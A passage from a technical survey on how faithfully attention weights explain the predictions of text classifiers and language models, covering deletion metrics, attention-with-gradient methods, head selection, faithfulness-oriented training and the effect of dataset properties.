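They then zero the vectors of the removed tokens and measure how much the next-token probabilities change, compared with the change from zeroing the whole input. They repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve. Higher scores are better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

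One study tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets, using raw attention from the last layer. On sufficiency, attention scored 0.493 in one model and 0.461 in the other, well above random scores (0.427 and 0.365) and close to the best methods (0.505 and 0.467). On comprehensiveness, attention scored about the same as random (0.768 against 0.779, and 0.507 against 0.499).

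The averages for comprehensiveness make attention look worse than it was on most datasets. In the first model, scores on BoolQ, a question-answering dataset, were several times as large as those on the other datasets and largely determined the average. Attention did better than random scores in seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset; the exceptions were BoolQ in one model and SST-2 in both. Raw attention thus seems to identify words that help sustain a prediction, but it is less reliable at identifying all the words the prediction depends on. Huang and Chan also note that most methods did better than random scores only when the test kept (or, for comprehensiveness, removed) more than about half of the input, far more than a short highlight would show.

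### Combining attention with gradients

Attention weights do better when an explanation also takes the output into account. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* multiplies each weight by the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to that weight. It sets negative gradients to zero and averages over all layers and heads:

$$M = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(l,h)} \circ \max\!\left(0,\, G^{(l,h)}\right)$$

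Here $A^{(l,h)}$ holds the attention weights of one head, $G^{(l,h)}$ holds the gradients, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The most successful version scores each word by the classification token's entry for it in $M$. The table compares this method with others on BERT classifiers. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency. This paper defines sufficiency as a loss of confidence, so lower values are better.

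| Dataset | Random | Attention only | Attention with gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.070 / 0.279 | 0.134 / 0.221 | 0.227 / 0.153 | 0.219 / 0.149 |
| IMDB | 0.039 / 0.302 | 0.133 / 0.237 | 0.236 / 0.208 | 0.178 / 0.179 |
| AG News | 0.020 / 0.296 | 0.087 / 0.208 | 0.144 / 0.170 | 0.163 / 0.160 |

Adding gradients improved both measures on every dataset and brought the method close to SHAP, which has to run the model many times. The combined method needs only one forward and one backward pass.

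The paper's improvement comes from its choice of which entries in $M$ to sum, not from its use of Shapley values. Grad-SAM, an earlier method that adds up the same products over all attending tokens, had a comprehensiveness of only 0.152 on SST-2. Restricting the sum to the classification token, whose vector the model uses for its prediction, raised this to 0.227. The paper presents its scores as Shapley values, but in the best version a group's payoff is a plain sum of entries in $M$, so the Shapley formula returns the same entries, as the paper notes.

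Other recent methods combine attention with gradients. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht use products of attention weights and gradients as the capacities in attention flow, and report that one of their variants beat earlier methods in most of their tests. Mersha and Kalita apply Integrated Gradients at every layer and use attention gradients only to track how tokens interact. They state that they do not treat attention by itself as a faithful explanation. These methods are better described as post-hoc explanations that use attention than as evidence that the weights alone explain a prediction.

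### Choosing the head that mattered

Attention weights can also be useful without such a product if the explainer picks the right head. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, using questions where they knew which text the model had used. They gave five language models passages that contradicted what the models had memorised. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have taken this from the passage, so a good explanation should highlight "Ankara" there.

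Their baseline picks an influential head in the last layer and displays its weights. Their own method, MechLight, searches every layer. If $r^{(l,h)}$ is what a head adds to the vector at the last position, and $u_a$ is the output layer's vector for answer $a$, the head's score for answer $a$ over a rival answer $b$ is

$$S^{(l,h)} = u_a \cdot r^{(l,h)} - u_b \cdot r^{(l,h)}$$

MechLight selects the head that most favours the model's answer and uses its attention weights as the explanation.

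Sun and colleagues ranked the tokens by each explanation and averaged the reciprocal of the answer's rank, so a score of 1 means the answer always came first. With two conflicting passages, MechLight scored 0.526, Integrated Gradients 0.436 and last-layer attention 0.162. MechLight and last-layer attention both show ordinary attention weights from one head, so the large difference between them comes from the choice of head.

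Some of MechLight's success follows from its design. A head that copies "Ankara" from the passage both attends to the word and raises its probability, so choosing heads that raise the answer's probability tends to select heads that attend to it. The method also requires a known rival answer, which is rarely available for an essay or a summary. It did less well at the broader task of identifying which of two passages the model had used, where the weights of its five top-ranked tokens removed only about a quarter of the uncertainty. In long contexts, both attention-based methods were biased towards the earlier passage, while Integrated Gradients and deletion were biased towards the later one.

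The largest model in these tests had 7 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues suggest that much larger models may divide the computation among more components, in which case the weights of a single head would explain less of the model's prediction.

### What a head does and why a model gave an answer

MechLight explains individual predictions, but much research on attention heads concerns what a head does in general. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Clark and colleagues (2019) found heads in BERT that link verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake", and pronouns to the people they refer to, such as "her" to "lawyer". These patterns show which words a head tends to attend to. To find out whether a head is needed, researchers set its output to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and measure the loss in performance. Using the average is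 less likely than using zero to put the model in a state that never occurs normally. Michel and colleagues (2019) tested each of BERT's 144 heads this way and found that most contributed little.

If removing an attention head reduces performance only slightly, the model may still have been using that head, because another head may do the same job. Similarly, deleting an important word may have little effect when other words provide the same evidence.

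A head's general function also doesn't explain a particular prediction. A head may link "her" to "lawyer" in thousands of sentences and still be irrelevant when the model classifies a review that mentions a lawyer, because later layers don't use the link. To test whether the head mattered for that review, a researcher has to remove or change its output and see whether the prediction changes. Even then, the head's weights identify only the positions it read from, and the vectors at those positions may carry information from other words.

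Explaining why the head attended to a position is a further task. An attention score is a dot product between a query and a key. If a researcher can write the query as a sum of interpretable features $q_a$ and the key as a sum of features $k_b$, the score splits exactly into contributions from pairs:

$$e = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_a \sum_b q_a \cdot k_b$$

For the head that links pronouns to people, a large term might pair a "looking for a person" feature in the query with an "is a person" feature in the key. This would explain the score by what the model represents at each position, which a heatmap cannot show. The attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, so a full explanation must also cover why those were lower. Even then, it would not show what the head copied from "lawyer" or whether the prediction depended on it.

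## Training models so that their attention weights are more faithful

Researchers have tried to make attention weights more faithful by adding terms to the loss or layers to the model. Some methods address a known cause of unfaithful weights, such as an encoder that mixes information from different words. Others train the weights directly, either to score well on tests of explanations or to match the words that people marked as reasons.

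### Keeping each vector close to its word

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, suspected that a BiLSTM's vectors drift away from their words because classification gives the encoder no reason to preserve them. They tried four changes to Jain and Wallace's classifier. Two put the word's original vector $x_t$ straight into the encoder's output, either by attaching it to $h_t$ (concatenation) or by adding it to $h_t$ (a residual connection). The third, tying, penalises the distance between the two vectors:

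$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - x_t \rVert^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The fourth change is to train the encoder on BERT's masked-word task as well as on classification. In this task, 15% of the words are masked and the encoder learns to predict each one from the vector at its position.

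They then shuffled the trained attention weights and measured the fall in F1. The table gives percentages for additive attention, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | F1, ordinary | F1, tying | F1, masked words | Fall after shuffling, ordinary | Fall, tying | Fall, masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 82.8 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
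| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

Tying lowers F1 by at most 1.2 points, and on most datasets it makes the predictions depend far more on how attention is distributed across positions. To see why, Tutek and Šnajder applied the output layer to each position's vector separately. In the ordinary AG News model, a single position gave the correct class an average probability of 0.887. Moving the weights can't change the prediction much when nearly every position already gives the same one. Tying lowered the average to 0.615, because the vectors of neutral words stayed close to the decision boundary.

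Concatenation hardly changed the effect of shuffling, except on 20 Newsgroups, and the residual connection gave similar results. Yet the residual connection raised the mutual information between words and their vectors about as much as tying did. A vector can therefore contain a lot of information about its own word and still encode the prediction for the whole text. For a heatmap to be faithful, each vector must also contain no information from the other words.

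A large fall after shuffling the weights shows that they matter, but it does not show that the largest weight is on the most influential word. Tutek and Šnajder don't claim that their changes are sufficient and call for tests on datasets where people have marked the relevant words.

### Making the vectors less alike

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, started from the same observation, that an LSTM's vectors are too similar for the weights to matter. They measured this with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each vector and the mean of all the vectors in the text:

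$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t, \bar{h})$$

A conicity of 1 means that all the vectors point in the same direction, so every weighted average of them does too. Ordinary LSTMs had values between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions.

They tried two remedies. The orthogonal LSTM removes from each new hidden state the component parallel to the sum of the earlier ones. The diversity LSTM keeps the standard architecture and adds $\lambda \cdot \text{conicity}(H)$ to the loss. On IMDB, the diversity LSTM reduced conicity from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%. Its accuracy fell by less than 3 points on every dataset except the CNN questions, where it fell from 63.1% to 58.2%. The orthogonal LSTM's accuracy changes varied more, with losses of 5 points on Diabetes and 9 on CNN but a gain of 16 on the bAbI questions that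 need two facts.

Both versions did better on the shuffling test, and deleting vectors in order of attention changed their decisions sooner on several datasets. These results partly follow from the design of the methods, which directly target the similarity that makes shuffling harmless. Conicity also does not depend on which word each vector belongs to, so if the encoder moved every vector to a different position, conicity would stay the same while the heatmap highlighted the wrong words.

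The better evidence therefore comes from tests on words. The Pearson correlation between attention weights and input gradients was higher in the diversity LSTM than in the ordinary LSTM on 13 of 14 datasets. It rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp reviews and fell only on SNLI, from 0.58 to 0.51.

Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a separate generator to select a short set of words from which each model could still classify the text. On SST, the share of attention on these words rose from 35% to 62%, even though the sets were shorter. On Amazon reviews, the share rose from 35% to 40%, but the selected words also grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so each of them received less attention on average.

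The new weights were also more plausible. On Yelp, where punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens, its share of attention fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. Computer science graduates who compared pairs of heatmaps preferred those of the diversity LSTM in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset.

### Scaling each position by a score for its word

Both of these studies tested only LSTMs, and their remedies may help transformers less. BERT already has residual connections and was trained to predict masked words, yet Brunner and colleagues found heavy mixing in its vectors. Fine-tuning normally drops the masked-word task, so keeping it might still help. Tutek and Šnajder's preliminary tests on deeper LSTMs are mildly encouraging. With three layers instead of one, shuffling lowered the ordinary IMDB model's score by only 1.4 points but still lowered the tied model's score by 21.3.

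Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, proposed a method that works with any encoder. Task-Scaling (TaSc) learns a score $\kappa_t$ for each word in the vocabulary, regardless of context, and multiplies it into the weighted sum:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\, \kappa_t\, h_t, \qquad \kappa_t = u_t \sum_{d} x_{t,d}$$

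This is Lin-TaSc, the simplest of three versions. The model learns the number $u_t$ for each word, and the second sum adds up the entries of the word's original vector. Another version learns a separate number for every entry, and the third passes the scaled vector through a small convolutional layer. Using a score that ignores context is meant to make the final vector depend more on individual words.

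They tested five encoders, including BERT, on five datasets. Lin-TaSc never lowered F1 by more than 0.02. To test faithfulness, they deleted words in three of the orders Serrano and Smith had used: by attention weight, by gradient and by the product of the two. The table gives averages for additive attention.

| Words ranked by | Decisions changed by deleting the top word, ordinary | With Lin-TaSc | Share of words deleted before the decision changed, ordinary | With Lin-TaSc |
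|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% | 7.3% | 44% | 39% |
| Gradient | 8.2% | 10.2% | 36% | 21% |
| Weight times gradient | 11.7% | 14.0% | 32% | 17% |

TaSc mostly improves rankings that use the gradient. For raw attention weights, it made results on the single-word test slightly worse, except with BERT, where they rose from 4.8% to 6.2%. This may be because a word's share of the sum under TaSc is $\alpha_t \kappa_t$, so a heatmap of $\alpha_t$ leaves out a factor that the model uses. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_t$ includes $\kappa_t$, which is why the other two rankings benefit. Someone who adopts TaSc but still shows heatmaps of the raw weights would therefore gain little.

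Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that, in 40 of 50 comparisons, weight times gradient in TaSc models needed fewer deletions to change the decision than three post-hoc methods did in ordinary models. But these comparisons are between different models, and in most settings adding TaSc also reduced the number of deletions the post-hoc methods needed. TaSc models therefore seem to change their decisions more easily whichever explanation guides the deletions, which probably accounts for some of the apparent gain in faithfulness.

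The BERT results concern a single attention layer added on top of BERT. The attention heads inside BERT, which are what most people mean by a transformer's attention, were left for future work.

### Training on the tests themselves

Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024), in *IvRA*, trained the attention inside transformers to score well on specific criteria. Their module gives learned weights to the features, heads and layers of a language model, and combines the attention into one score per token. The model produces these scores alongside its prediction. Each criterion has its own loss:

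- Simulatability is how well a second model can learn to imitate the first one's predictions when it trains with the explanations.
- Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the deletion scores used in ERASER, with sufficiency measured as a loss of confidence, so that lower is better.
- Consistency is how closely the similarity between two explanations follows the similarity between the model's internal vectors for the two texts.

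For comprehensiveness, let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class and $\hat{e}$ the highest-scoring tokens. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = \max\big(0,\; \mu + \log p(x \setminus \hat{e}) - \log p(x)\big)$$

With $\mu = 1$, the value used in the main experiments, the loss reaches zero once deleting these tokens cuts the probability to about 37% of its original value.

The table compares ordinary last-layer attention with the better of two versions of IvRA, using the transformer ELECTRA on IMDB. The last column shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on IMDB, SNLI and the question-answering dataset SQuAD.

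| Criterion trained | Last-layer attention | IvRA | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.916 | 0.944 | −0.4 / −1.4 / −0.9 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.115 | 0.323 | −2.3 / −3.7 / −1.9 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.130 | 0.040 | −0.2 / −0.9 / −0.5 |
| Consistency | 0.312 | 0.378 | −7.8 / −6.5 / −10.4 |

The gains on the deletion scores are large, and Xie and colleagues found similar ones with GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. But a model can reduce the comprehensiveness loss either by giving high scores to words that matter or by becoming less confident whenever words are missing. The latter raised attention's score in Hsia and colleagues' experiment, even though the highlighted words stayed the same. A score is weak evidence of faithfulness when the model was trained to improve it, and Xie and colleagues report no test with planted evidence,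 which might have shown whether the explanations became more faithful.

Models trained on several criteria at once also did worse on each criterion than models trained on that criterion alone. Consistency conflicted most with the others, while simulatability and sufficiency were the most compatible. A developer who uses IvRA therefore has to decide before training what the explanation is for.

### Training on words that people marked

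A more popular approach is to show the model which words people consider relevant. Annotators highlight the words that justify each label, and training adds a second loss for attention that differs from their highlights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$$

If a reviewer marks "tedious" and "overlong", the target attention weights might be 0.5 for each of those words and zero for every other word. Researchers hope the model will then rely on the same evidence as people, and so make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar texts.

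Earlier studies had reported such improvements, but Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, added a missing control. For each text, they also trained attention on an equal number of randomly chosen words, avoiding the marked ones where possible. They tested BERT and DeBERTa, a related transformer, on sentiment, hate speech and stance detection. Training attention on the marked words improved performance, mostly when there were only 100 or 200 training examples, but training it on random words often helped just as much.

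They suspected that the extra attention loss acts as noise, which keeps a model from memorising its training data. To test this, they trained models on shuffled labels, which a model can fit only by memorising. BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps without the attention loss, but the models trained with it did not, and the curves for marked and random words looked much alike. This supports the noise explanation, so better accuracy is not evidence that a model has adopted human reasons.

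The benefit is also unreliable. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) tested attention training on 14 tasks with four transformers. Average performance improved on 6 tasks each for BERT and GPT-Neo, 7 for Pythia and 8 for ModernBERT.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also used SHAP to see whether the models relied more on the marked words. Training changed the attention weights as intended, but the attention weights' agreement with the marked words did not correlate with the SHAP scores' agreement with them.

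Marked words did help in an experiment with a planted cue. In some of 500 film reviews, Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the full stops to exclamation marks if the review was positive and to question marks if it was negative. They then tested the models on unaltered reviews and on reviews with the cue reversed. The table gives F1 scores for models trained with the cue in 75% of the reviews. The attention loss was squared error for BERT and absolute error for DeBERTa.

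| Model | Test reviews | No attention loss | Random words | Marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | unaltered | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| BERT | cue reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa | unaltered | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| DeBERTa | cue reversed | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

BERT learned much more about the text itself when its attention loss used marked words, but it still followed the punctuation cue whenever that cue was present, as its score of 0.01 shows. The choice of loss also matters, because DeBERTa trained with squared error did no better with marked words than with random ones.

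SHAP did not reflect these changes in behaviour. This weakens the earlier SHAP result, because a method that misses a real change in what a model uses can't show that nothing changed elsewhere.

### Changing the weights without changing what the model uses

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, studied the same question with more explanation methods. They trained BigBird-RoBERTa, a transformer for long texts, on SST sentences and measured how often each method ranked a marked word above an unmarked one. A score of 50 is chance. The table gives averages over 15 runs for top-layer attention, rollout, gradient times input, and DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through all the layers.

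| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | DecompX | F1, SST | F1, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| Top-layer attention, joint loss | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.9 |
| Top-layer attention, strict limit | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.7 |
| Rollout, strict limit | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.2 |

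In the second row, training moved top-layer attention onto the marked words but did not change any other measure in the table. The small gain on IMDB, which the model had not trained on, therefore can't be attributed to greater reliance on those words. Ferreira and colleagues found that such gains occurred largely because fewer runs generalised badly.

Context mixing makes this outcome easy to produce. Suppose an annotator marks only "tedious" in "tedious overlong film", but after a lower layer mixes the words, the vector at the first position comes mostly from "overlong". The top layer can put all its attention on that position and match the annotator perfectly, while most of the average still comes from "overlong". Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the explanation loss. Consistent with their account, attention shifted toward the marked words only in the top layer and stayed much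 the same in the layers below.

Training attention can therefore change the weights, what the model uses, or both, and we cannot tell which from the weights alone. This also applies to the small classifier, where the encoder could still change in response to a loss on the weights alone. Tutek and Šnajder's tying penalty avoids this problem because it acts on the encoder.

To force a real change, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the joint loss with a strict limit:

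$$\min\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} \le b$$

They set $b$ close to the lowest explanation loss the model could reach when trained on that loss alone. The limit again had little effect on most other measures when applied to top-layer attention. When applied to rollout, which combines the attention of all layers, it raised every measure in the table, so the model probably came to rely more on the marked words. However, F1 fell by 3.3 points on SST and 2 on IMDB. The words that people mark may not be all the evidence a model needs, and annotators do not always mark every relevant word.

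*Learning to Explain* (2026) trains on marked words in a different way. Its method, ExpNet, learns which patterns in a transformer's attention go with the words that people consider important, and uses those patterns to produce highlights. The paper argues that agreement with people is a more principled standard than deletion tests for high-stakes uses. This argument is hard to accept in the case of Jacovi and Goldberg's judge, who needs to know what the forecast depended on.

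The reversed punctuation is a more direct check on training, because it measures what a model uses without relying on any explanation method. After training a model's attention on marked words, a developer can alter the words that should no longer matter and see whether the predictions change. If they do, the model still uses those words, even if it now gives them little attention.

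## Which properties of a dataset make attention weights more reliable

Even with ordinary training, attention weights are more reliable on some datasets than on others. Researchers have studied the effects of the frequency of informative words, and of noisy or redundant features, mostly by building synthetic datasets and changing one property at a time. They have studied the effects of decisive words, the kind of task and the length of key phrases mostly by comparing a few real datasets. This evidence is weaker because real datasets differ in many ways at once.

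### A few decisive words

An informative token is a word or other input element that strongly indicates the correct label by itself. Jain and Wallace think such words made the Diabetes records an exception in their shuffling test, where moving the weights changed the predictions for patients classified as diabetic. They also had difficulty finding very different weights for these patients through adversarial search, though they found them easily for patients without diabetes. They conjecture that a few words in a discharge summary are near-certain signs of diabetes, and that the prediction drops considerably when attention misses them.

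The weighted average shows why only one class would behave this way. Suppose a summary of 1,858 words mentions a diabetes drug once. Before weighting, the drug's position contributes 10 and every other position contributes −2, with positive numbers favouring "diabetic". If the drug has 60% of the attention, the weighted average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2), or 5.2, which corresponds to a probability of 99%. A random shuffle of the weights almost always moves that 60% to another word, so the average falls to about −2 and the probability to 12%. In a summary with no sign of diabetes, every position contributes −2, so the average is −2 whatever the weights are.

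Wiegreffe and Pinter found the same difference between the classes when they trained whole adversarial models. For patients with diabetes, even a modest change in attention came with a large change in predictions. They had expected this because the task is to detect a condition that most patients in the dataset do not have. Learned attention also outperformed uniform weights by a wider margin on Diabetes than on any of their other datasets.

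None of these experiments varied the number of decisive words, so the explanation remains a conjecture. Diabetes also has much longer texts than most of the other datasets, and only 17% of its training examples are positive. Decisive words also don't make the whole heatmap reliable. Attention agreed less with leave-one-out importance for patients classified as diabetic than for the others. The two findings are compatible because the correlation compares rankings of nearly 2,000 words, while shuffling mainly tests whether the few words with large weights matter.

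### How training favours words tied to one label

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, explain why training tends to give such words high attention. They study a two-class model with dot-product attention and no encoder, so each word $w$ has the same vector $x_w$ in every text. They follow two numbers for each word:

$$e_w = \frac{q \cdot x_w}{\lambda}, \qquad s_w = \theta \cdot x_w$$

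The attention score $e_w$ goes into the softmax, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor, usually the square root of the vector length. The polarity score $s_w$ is the word's contribution before weighting. As before, the output for a text is $z = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t$. The effect of a small increase in one position's attention score is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_t} = \alpha_t\,(s_t - z)$$

so more attention to a word helps only if the word supports the correct label more strongly than the text's current average does. In the earlier example "tedious overlong film", the contributions were 0.1, 1.0 and −2, and $z$ was 0.13. The derivatives are −0.02, 0.21 and −0.19. If the correct label is "negative", training on this review raises the attention score of "overlong", lowers that of "film" and hardly changes that of "tedious".

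Sun and Lu add up such effects over all $M$ training texts. Near the end of training, the two scores change at these rates:

$$\frac{de_w}{d\tau} = \frac{1}{M\lambda^2}\Big[\lambda\,(q\cdot\theta)\,\pi_w + \lVert q\rVert^2 \rho_w + F_w\Big]$$

$$\frac{ds_w}{d\tau} = \frac{1}{M}\Big[\frac{q\cdot\theta}{\lambda}\,\rho_w + \lVert\theta\rVert^2 \pi_w + C_w\Big]$$

$$\pi_w = \sum y_i\,\beta_i\,\alpha_{i,t}, \qquad \rho_w = \sum y_i\,\beta_i\,\alpha_{i,t}\,(s_w - z_i)$$

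The sums cover every occurrence of the word, at position $t$ of text $i$. The label $y_i$ is 1 or −1, and $\beta_i$ is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. $F_w$ and $C_w$ carry similar effects between words with related vectors.

The quantity $\rho_w$ makes attention interpretable here. It is positive for a strongly positive word that occurs only in positive texts, and also for a strongly negative word in negative texts, because $y_i$ and $s_w - z_i$ both change sign. Training therefore raises the attention scores of both words. Sun and Lu take $\rho_w$ to be about zero for neutral words, which occur equally often in both classes. But it should usually be negative for these words once the model classifies most texts correctly, because a neutral word supports the label less than the rest of the text does. This correction strengthens their conclusion, since training then also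 lowers the attention scores of neutral words.

The scaling factor $\lambda$ can spoil this result. Since $\pi_w$ is positive for positive words and negative for negative ones, the term $\lambda\,(q\cdot\theta)\,\pi_w$ raises the attention scores of one class's words and lowers those of the other's, and this term dominates when $\lambda$ is large. A very small $\lambda$ enlarges the term with $\rho_w$ in the second equation, which pushes the polarity scores of positive and negative words in the same direction.

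Sun and Lu checked these predictions on SST, IMDB and 20 Newsgroups. They counted a word as positive or negative if more than three-quarters of its occurrences were in that class. With $\lambda = 10$, words tied to either class generally had higher attention scores than neutral words. On SST with $\lambda = 100$, the positive words had lower scores than the neutral ones. Accuracy was a poor indicator of this change, since it was 82.2% with $\lambda = 10$ and 81.2% with $\lambda = 100$. At the higher setting, the attention weights are nearly equal and the model relies on the polarity scores instead.

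In this model, high attention on words tied to a label is good evidence that the attention weights are faithful, because no encoder moves information between positions and those words also have large polarity scores. However, some texts contain no such word. In the SST example "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores, and "progress" received the largest weight only because its score was the least negative.

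### How often informative words occur

The derivative $\alpha_t(s_t - z)$ also suggests what happens when informative words are common. If every word in a text supports the label equally, $s_t - z$ is zero everywhere and training has no reason to prefer one word to another. Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, tested the effect of frequency with a score called AtteFa, which builds on Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training. It has three steps:

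1. Train a base model in the ordinary way.
2. Train an adversary whose predictions should stay close to the base model's while its attention moves as far away as possible.
3. Divide the change in the predictions by the change in attention.

The adversary's loss and the final score are

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{TVD}}{0.5} - \frac{\mathrm{JSD}}{\ln 2}, \qquad \mathrm{AtteFa} = \min\left(\frac{\mathrm{TVD}/0.5}{\mathrm{JSD}/\ln 2},\; 1\right)$$

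Amini and Kosseim compute the TVD from a single output probability, so its maximum is 0.5. Wiegreffe and Pinter had to try many values of a balancing parameter, but this is unnecessary once both distances are scaled to range from 0 to 1. If the adversary's attention is completely different from the original model's and the predicted probabilities change by 0.10 on average, AtteFa is 0.10. A score near 0 means that attention can change freely without affecting the predictions.

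Their synthetic texts are 50 to 100 words long. Each contains some words from a list of positive or negative terms, depending on its label, and the word "something" in all remaining positions. They trained nine adversaries per dataset, with an LSTM and with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. The last column counts the simple-encoder adversaries that kept almost all of the base model's predictions.

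| Informative words per text | AtteFa, LSTM | AtteFa, simple encoder | Successful adversaries, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.815 | 0 of 9 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.509 | 0 of 9 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.499 | 0 of 9 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.503 | 0 of 9 |
| 25% of words | 0.001 | 0.272 | 4 of 9 |
| 50% of words | 0.001 | 0.198 | 5 of 9 |
| 75% of words | 0.000 | 0.001 | 9 of 9 |
| All words | 0.000 | 0.000 | 9 of 9 |

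Amini and Kosseim conclude that attention is generally less faithful when informative words are more frequent. The last column supports this conclusion better than the scores do. With up to ten informative words, every simple-encoder adversary had an F1 of either 0 or 0.662, as happens when a model assigns practically every text to the same class. In a balanced dataset, such a model changes about half of the predictions, which adds 0.5 to the loss, but completely different attention subtracts 1. This model therefore has a lower loss than an exact copy of the base model. Its AtteFa is about 0.5, the score in the rows for two, five and ten words.

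The higher score for one informative word is also misleading. The predictions changed slightly less than with two words, but the score was higher because the change was divided by a smaller JSD (0.393, compared with 0.670). If the base model had put all its attention on the informative word, an adversary could have moved all of that attention to other words, and the score would have been about 0.5. A base model with better attention can therefore get a lower AtteFa.

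Still, the number of successful adversaries rises from none to all nine as informative words become more common. The experiment varied their frequency in a controlled way, so the result is good evidence that frequent informative words make attention easier to replace.

The encoder mattered even more. With an LSTM and a single informative word, adversarial models shifted their attention almost completely and still had an average F1 of 0.947, compared with 0.974 for the base model. Amini and Kosseim attribute this to context mixing, so having few informative words offers little protection if the encoder can copy their information to other positions.

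### AtteFa on real datasets

Amini and Kosseim also applied the score to six of Jain and Wallace's datasets. The last column gives the average F1 of the simple-encoder adversaries, with the base model's F1 in brackets.

| Dataset | AtteFa, LSTM | AtteFa, simple encoder | F1 of simple-encoder adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.037 | 0.295 | 0.134 (0.665) |
| Anaemia | 0.116 | 0.186 | 0.832 (0.915) |
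| SST | 0.076 | 0.365 | 0.605 (0.816) |
| IMDB | 0.077 | 0.383 | 0.158 (0.882) |
| AG News | 0.014 | 0.356 | 0.610 (0.956) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.093 | 0.444 | 0.340 (0.878) |

They suggest that the simple encoder scores lower here than on the synthetic texts with one to ten informative words because real texts contain many informative words. They may be right, but the encoder's scores are a poor basis for comparing datasets. All of its adversaries lost accuracy, and some lost most of it. The least an adversary can lose by ignoring the text also depends on the balance of the classes. About 80% of the Diabetes test patients do not have the condition, so an adversary that always predicts "no" matches most of the base model's predictions and gets a low score.

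The LSTM's adversaries had F1 scores close to the base model's, so the LSTM's AtteFa scores are easier to interpret. But a model trained only to imitate another still makes some errors, and AtteFa counts these as evidence of faithfulness. On SST, the adversaries' average TVD was 0.034, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's imitator, which was not trained to change its attention, had a TVD of 0.032. The SST score of 0.076 may therefore reflect little more than ordinary imitation error. On Anaemia, the corresponding figures were 0.058 and 0.008, so changing the attention did make the base model's predictions harder to reproduce. This fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's remark that positive cases in Anaemia contain a handful of indicative words.

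The LSTM score for Diabetes is probably low because AtteFa averages over all patients, and most of them belong to the class where attention weights can change with little effect on the prediction. The low score therefore may not contradict Jain and Wallace's exception, although it seems to. A single score for a dataset doesn't show whether the weights are much more reliable for one class or group of texts.

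### One text or two

The kind of task also affects how much a prediction depends on the weights. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) argues that attention over a single text works like a gate, a component that only scales each vector up or down. In a sentiment classifier the query is the same for every review, so the score at a position depends only on the vector there. With $g(h_t) = \exp(e_t)$, each term of the average is

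$$\alpha_t h_t = \frac{g(h_t)\,h_t}{\sum_s g(h_s)}$$

In a task with one text, the encoder could scale the words itself, apart from the softmax's shared denominator, so the model may not need the attention weights to select anything. In a task with two texts, the query comes from the other text, so a question about Sandra and a question about John require different weights over the same story. The same argument applies to text generation. A translation model needs a new query for each word it writes and has to draw on different source words each time.

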